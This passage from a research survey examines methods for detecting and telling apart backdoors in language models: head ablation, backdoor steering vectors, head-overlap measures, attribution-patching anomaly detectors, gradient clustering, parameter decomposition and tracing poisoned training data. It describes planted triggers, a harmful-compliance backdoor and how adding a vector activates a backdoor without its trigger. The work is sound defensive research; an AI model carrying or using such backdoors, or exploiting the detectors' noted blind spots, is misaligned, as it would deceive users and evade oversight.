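| Harmful compliance | 75.78 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 78.91 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, version listed at ICML 2026) claims that removing about 3% of attention heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%. Only two of the six models, both based on Llama, fit that claim. In the Qwen model that refuses requests, the attack success rate was higher with 32 heads removed than with 16.

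The ranking identifies heads that can produce the reply when their output is added, while the removal test checks whether the model can produce it without them. A refusal may survive the removal because ordinary chat models can already refuse, and other heads can take over. A short list of top heads is therefore an incomplete description of a backdoor, which matters if a defender plans to compare two such lists.

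Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to get a "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to one layer's activations can activate the backdoor without its trigger, and subtracting it can suppress the backdoor when the trigger is present. At the best layer for each Llama model, adding the vector raised the ASR on clean prompts from 0% to between 48% and 85%, and subtracting it lowered the ASR on triggered prompts to below 5%. The vector worked less reliably on Qwen, where subtracting it reduced the ASR of the harmful-compliance backdoor only from 78.91% to 55.86%. Vectors built from random heads had little effect on either model.

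If one model had two backdoors, A and B, an experimenter could subtract A's vector and check whether B still works, then do the reverse. Yu and colleagues couldn't run this test because each of their models had only one backdoor. They also don't compare the top heads of different backdoors.

### When a lower attack success rate is misleading

For the refusal backdoor, ASR counts only replies that contain one exact sentence. A model that switches from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" no longer counts as backdoored, although it still refuses to help.

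In an independent replication, after 32 heads were removed from the Llama model, the exact sentence appeared in about 65% of replies to new triggered prompts, but the model still refused about 99% of them. Subtracting the backdoor vector looked more effective by the standard measure, which fell by about 95 percentage points. Yet the model gave good answers to only 30% of triggered prompts, compared with 66% of prompts without the trigger. Subtraction therefore restored less than half of the model's normal rate of good answers. On Qwen, it restored about 28%.

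The choice of measure also changed which layer seemed best. On Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. Removing heads also harmed replies to ordinary prompts. The replication used another language model to judge the replies, and a manual check of 280 replies found the judge to be about 95% accurate.

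The same problem could distort the removal test from the previous section. Suppose that after backdoor A's heads are removed, the model still refuses when backdoor B is triggered, but in slightly different words. B's ASR drops to zero, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that B needed those heads. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter should classify the replies by whether they refuse, not by their exact wording, and measure how often the model gives normal answers again.

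### Measuring the overlap between two backdoors

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* did compare the heads behind two triggers in the same model, using Gaperon's French and German triggers. The comparison works as follows:

1. Take English passages that end with the French trigger, and copies that end with a fake trigger of the same length.
2. Average each head's output over the passages with the real trigger.
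3. Insert this average into the runs with the fake trigger, one head at a time, and measure how much more likely the first French token becomes.
4. Keep the ten heads with the largest effects.
5. Do the same for German and compare the two lists.

If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of heads, the Jaccard index measures their overlap:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{s}{20 - s}$$

where $s$ is the number of heads in both sets. The index was 0.18 in the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.33 in the model with 8 billion and 0.43 in the model with 24 billion. These values correspond to three, five and six shared heads out of ten. Two random sets of ten from 1,000 heads would share only 0.1 heads on average, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

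But random heads are a weak baseline, because both triggers have to change the language of the output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also identified the heads that represent French and German in ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 between the French trigger's heads and those for ordinary French, and 0.43 for the same comparison in German. The two triggers' heads therefore overlapped no more with each other than with the heads for ordinary text in their own languages. Ordinary Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, also used many of the same heads.

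The overlap could therefore come entirely from a shared output stage. Suppose four heads are only on the French trigger's list, four others are only on the German trigger's list, and six heads that help set the output language are on both. The index is then 6/14, or 0.43, even if the model recognises the two triggers in completely separate ways.

The same head can also affect two inputs differently. The researchers averaged the output of the most shared head in each model under four conditions: the French trigger, the German trigger, ordinary French and ordinary German. For the same language, the outputs with and without the trigger usually pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, at 0.13. Similarities between French and German outputs were closer to zero. The head seems to carry a signal for whichever language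 comes next, so it can appear in both lists without having the same effect for both triggers.

A fairer comparison would separate recognising the trigger from producing the output. The Gaperon models form a representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers, while most of the top-ranked heads in the 8-billion-parameter model lie in the upper third. Ranking heads by their effect on the next French or German word may therefore favour those that produce the output over those that detect the trigger.

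*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another way to find heads that read a trigger, by measuring how much attention each head gives it. In backdoored models, the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention gave the trigger an average weight of 0.89, compared with 0.08 for other tokens. In clean models, the corresponding weight on the trigger was 0.21. An experimenter could find these heads for each trigger and compute their overlap separately from the overlap of the output heads.

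Removing heads would then show whether the overlap matters. If A and B share six heads, the experimenter can remove the shared heads, the heads found only for A, and the heads found only for B in three separate runs. If two recognisers feed one output stage, removing the shared heads should weaken both backdoors, and removing either of the other sets should weaken only one. Redundant heads could hide this pattern, as the results for the refusal backdoor suggest, so a lack of effect would be harder to interpret.

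Lin and colleagues ran part of this test on their Qwen model with three triggers. They disrupted individual heads in each trigger's most important layer by making each head spread its attention evenly. This cut the ASR by an average of 54% and 48% for the two triggers they had added. For the original trigger, the average reduction was 40% before they added the others and 94% afterwards. These averages measure how much each trigger depends on single heads, but not whether the triggers depend on the same heads.

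### Estimating effects with attribution patching

Replacing one head's output at a time requires a separate run for every head and prompt. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run of the model and one gradient computation. If a component's activation is $a$, its replacement is $a'$, and $S$ is some measure of the output, the estimated effect is

$$\Delta S \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

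The first factor is the change in the activation, and the second is how sensitive $S$ is to a small change in it. Suppose a head's output is $(2, 1)$, its average over other prompts is $(1, 1)$, and the gradient is $(0.5, 3)$. Replacing the output with the average should lower $S$ by 0.5. The large second entry of the gradient has no effect because that part of the activation doesn't change.

The estimate assumes that $S$ is linear between $a$ and $a'$. If a backdoor pushes an activation far beyond the point where it has its full effect, a small change makes no difference and the gradient is zero. For example, let $S$ equal the activation up to a maximum of 1. If the activation is 2, attribution patching predicts that replacing it with 0 has no effect, but $S$ actually drops by 1.

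EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, used these estimates to build anomaly detectors for the quirky models described earlier. For each prompt, the researchers estimated how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", which gave one number per head. They checked whether a prompt's numbers looked unusual compared with those for trusted prompts.

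Johnston and colleagues compared these detectors with ones that use activations directly. They scored each prompt by Mahalanobis distance or by local outlier factor, which measures whether a point is more isolated than its neighbours. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
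| Attribution patching, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

On Mistral, the two kinds of detector did about equally well, while on Llama the activation detectors did better. The gap on Mistral was wider when the detectors could also use unlabelled test prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.936 for the best activation detector and 0.864 for EleutherAI's best detector based on attribution patching. Combining the two kinds of information didn't help much.

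However, attribution patching did much better on one task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On Mistral, its AUROC with the local outlier factor was 0.957, compared with 0.513 for activations. Across tasks and layers, the performance of two activation detectors correlated at 0.97, while that of an activation detector and an attribution detector correlated at only 0.60. The two approaches therefore seem to detect somewhat different things.

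These results don't show whether attribution patching can separate anomalies that a defender has already found, because an effect that detects anomalies poorly may still separate them well. Suppose one head's effect ranges from −1 to 1 on trusted prompts, but is about −0.8 with trigger A and 0.8 with trigger B. A detector that uses this head would miss both backdoors because both values fall within the normal range. But once another detector has flagged the prompts, the same head's effect separates them easily.

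The opposite can also happen, since a good detector may rely on an effect that both backdoors share. EleutherAI's models can't be used to settle the question because each had only one unusual way of answering, Bob's faulty rule. EleutherAI noted that the number of anomalous modes could matter, since a batch of test prompts is most useful when it contains many examples of each.

EleutherAI's maps also show why counting groups can be misleading. In a task about city populations, the estimated effects in layer 1 separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, but Bob's formed a shape with two spikes. EleutherAI suggested that the spikes might reflect the size of Bob's errors, but didn't check. A defender who counted each spike as a separate mechanism would overcount, because the experimenters had planted only one.

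A defender with flagged prompts can also use a form of attribution patching that is unsuitable for detection because it requires known examples of anomalous behaviour. EleutherAI replaced activations on Alice prompts with those from otherwise identical Bob prompts and estimated the effect of each connection between components. In several tasks, a connection between MLP layers 30 and 31, near the model's output, strongly affected whether the model gave Alice's or Bob's answer.

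The tasks involved different faulty rules, so this shared connection probably reflects a common way of switching between answers. It is another example of a late component that different mechanisms may share. Attention-head rankings would have missed it because it connects two MLP layers. A defender using this method to compare two backdoors would need prompts for each that closely match their clean versions, and $S$ would have to measure the relevant output. For example, the difference between "Yes" and "No" would help little with a backdoor that switches the text into French.

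### Clustering gradients and decomposing weights

Other methods look for mechanisms in the weights rather than the activations. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud and colleagues, proposed that a language model consists of many separate modules, each with its own skill. It used gradients to look for these modules, because if two predictions use different modules, their losses should be sensitive to different weights.

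The method computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss for each prediction, then measures the cosine similarity of every pair:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

It then applies spectral clustering, which groups items by the strength of the links between them. Michaud and colleagues found many coherent groups of predictions this way, but called gradient similarity a "crude" proxy for similar mechanisms.

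Correlations between loss traces can approach this cosine similarity, as described earlier. Gradient clustering takes much less compute because it needs one gradient per input instead of hundreds of sampled models, but it doesn't give extra weight to flat directions. It may also be unreliable for a strong backdoor. When the model assigns its reply a probability close to 1, the gradient is tiny, and its direction depends heavily on which other words get the remaining probability.

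Gradients are also hard to store, since each has as many entries as the model has parameters. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reduces their size with random projections, which roughly preserve the angles between them. It clusters the gradients of training data that mixes different ways of solving a problem, without labels for which way each example uses. A defender could use the same procedure on flagged inputs.

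A larger problem is that clustering puts each input in one group, even if the input uses several mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that "clustering gradients does not decompose them". Michaud and colleagues assume that each prediction involves only one module, and acknowledge that this is probably unrealistic. Suppose inputs with trigger A have the gradient $(1, 1, 0)$ and inputs with trigger B have $(1, 0, 1)$, where the first entry represents a shared output step and the others represent separate recognisers. The cosine similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm has to either merge the two sets of inputs, which hides the separate recognisers, or separate them, which hides the shared output step.

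*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition to address this. It treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and divides it into components that add up to the original:

$$\theta = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \theta_c$$

Many divisions satisfy this equation, so the method also looks for simple components and tries to use as few as possible on each input. A component can span several layers. The output is a set of components and a list of the ones each input needs.

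For two backdoors, such lists would be more informative than a grouping. If backdoor A's inputs depend on components 1 and 2 and backdoor B's on 1 and 3, the backdoors share only component 1. The experimenter could then delete component 2 and check that A stops working while B continues. The experimenter would not have to decide in advance whether the pair counts as one mechanism or two.

The original method requires a lot of memory because every component is as large as the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller pieces, each a matrix made from two vectors. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each piece needs 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The newer method also learns to predict which pieces an input needs, whereas the original estimates this from gradients.

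*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends this line of work to small transformers. It also describes local loss landscape decomposition, a related method that breaks gradients, rather than weights, into reusable directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces an adversarial version for language models. It is still unclear how well any of these methods would handle backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size used in many of the experiments above.

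The choice of inputs could also affect the decomposition. If it uses only ordinary text, nothing in the process favours giving a backdoor its own component, because no input depends on the backdoor. The weights behind two backdoors might then end up together in one leftover component. Including flagged inputs should help, but inputs with rare triggers would probably have to be repeated to have much influence.

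*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) provides some evidence that separating weight directions can reveal distinctions that the total loss hides. It clustered examples by how their losses changed while a model learned addition. Clusters based on the total loss largely recovered which digit of the answer the model was predicting, but not whether the sum involved carrying. When the researchers measured changes in loss along separate directions in the weights, one direction produced a cluster of thousands digits and another produced a cluster of examples with carrying.

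Two backdoors might separate in the same way, even if their total losses look alike. However, a defender would need copies of the model saved at different stages of training to use this method. Someone with only the finished weights would have to apply the same idea to variations around the final model.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

Several methods look for the poisoned training examples behind a model's output. Each ranks the training examples by how much they seem to have contributed to that output. If two flagged outputs come from different sets of poisoned examples, different backdoors may have caused them.

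The first step works quite well in some cases. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 instruction examples by adding the prefix "TY" and changing the sentiment of the reply. Its method uses gradients of the model's internal representations, and for triggered outputs it ranked the poisoned examples above the clean ones almost perfectly. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly, which the researchers attribute to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were.

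*Daunce* (2025) applied another method to GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, commercial models whose weights aren't public. In the examples it presents, the method consistently traced outputs from a successful trigger to poisoned training data.

To separate backdoors, a defender could make a table of influence scores, with a row for each flagged output and a column for each training example, and group similar rows. Comparing only the top few examples in each row could make outputs from the same backdoor look unrelated. If a backdoor has 250 poisoned examples that contribute equally, each output's top ten may be a somewhat random selection from that set, and two random sets of ten from 250 share only 0.4 examples on average. Comparing whole rows, or grouping similar training examples first, would reduce this problem.

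The scores may also reflect wording rather than influence. With a fixed trigger such as "TY", an ordinary text search would find the poisoned examples too. *Daunce* reports that the examples retrieved for the two GPT models shared grammatical patterns around the trigger word, such as a subject before it and a verb after it. The method might therefore retrieve different examples for two outputs from the same backdoor because their sentences differ in structure.

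*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes a useful control in its experiments with Qwen3 8B. The trigger leads to a wrong answer only in certain contexts, and some training examples contain the trigger but have the right answer. A good method should identify the poisoned examples without flagging these harmless ones, whereas a text search for the trigger would flag both.

The same work finds that results depend on how the researcher defines the behaviour to explain. When the training data contained both wrong answers and mismatched explanations, the method found different kinds of corrupted example depending on which part of the output the researchers scored. A defender who groups outputs by their sources should therefore score them all in the same way, because otherwise the groups may reflect differences in how the behaviour was defined. *On Representational and Functional Alignment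 of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of attribution method can give incomplete results, and that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Groups that appear under two different types of method would be more convincing.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues' models with three triggers would suit a first test. Each trigger has 150 poisoned examples, so an experimenter could check whether an output caused by "James Bond" traces mostly to the examples with that name or to all 450. The second result would be consistent with a shared label-changing step that all three sets of examples helped to train. Because the triggers are fixed names, the experimenter would also need harmless examples that contain them, or triggers based on a topic that can be worded in different ways.

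Even a clean separation by source wouldn't prove the model has two mechanisms. Two attackers might use similar triggers, and the model could learn a single mechanism from both datasets. One attacker's data could also teach a model several mechanisms, as with a hybrid trigger that has several parts. Data attribution is therefore better suited to finding where a behaviour came from than to finding how the model carries it out.

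The method also requires the training data, because it has to score each example. Someone who downloads only the finished weights can't recover a list of training examples from them, but can still compare flagged inputs with each other.

A company that trains a downloaded model further has its own data but not the original developer's. If the backdoor was already in the downloaded model, none of the company's examples caused it. The attribution method will still rank some of them first, so the company needs to know how high genuine sources usually score. It could plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy and measure the scores of the examples that caused it. If the company's data contains examples that score about as high for one group of flagged outputs but none that do for another, the second group may come from a backdoor that was already in the downloaded model.
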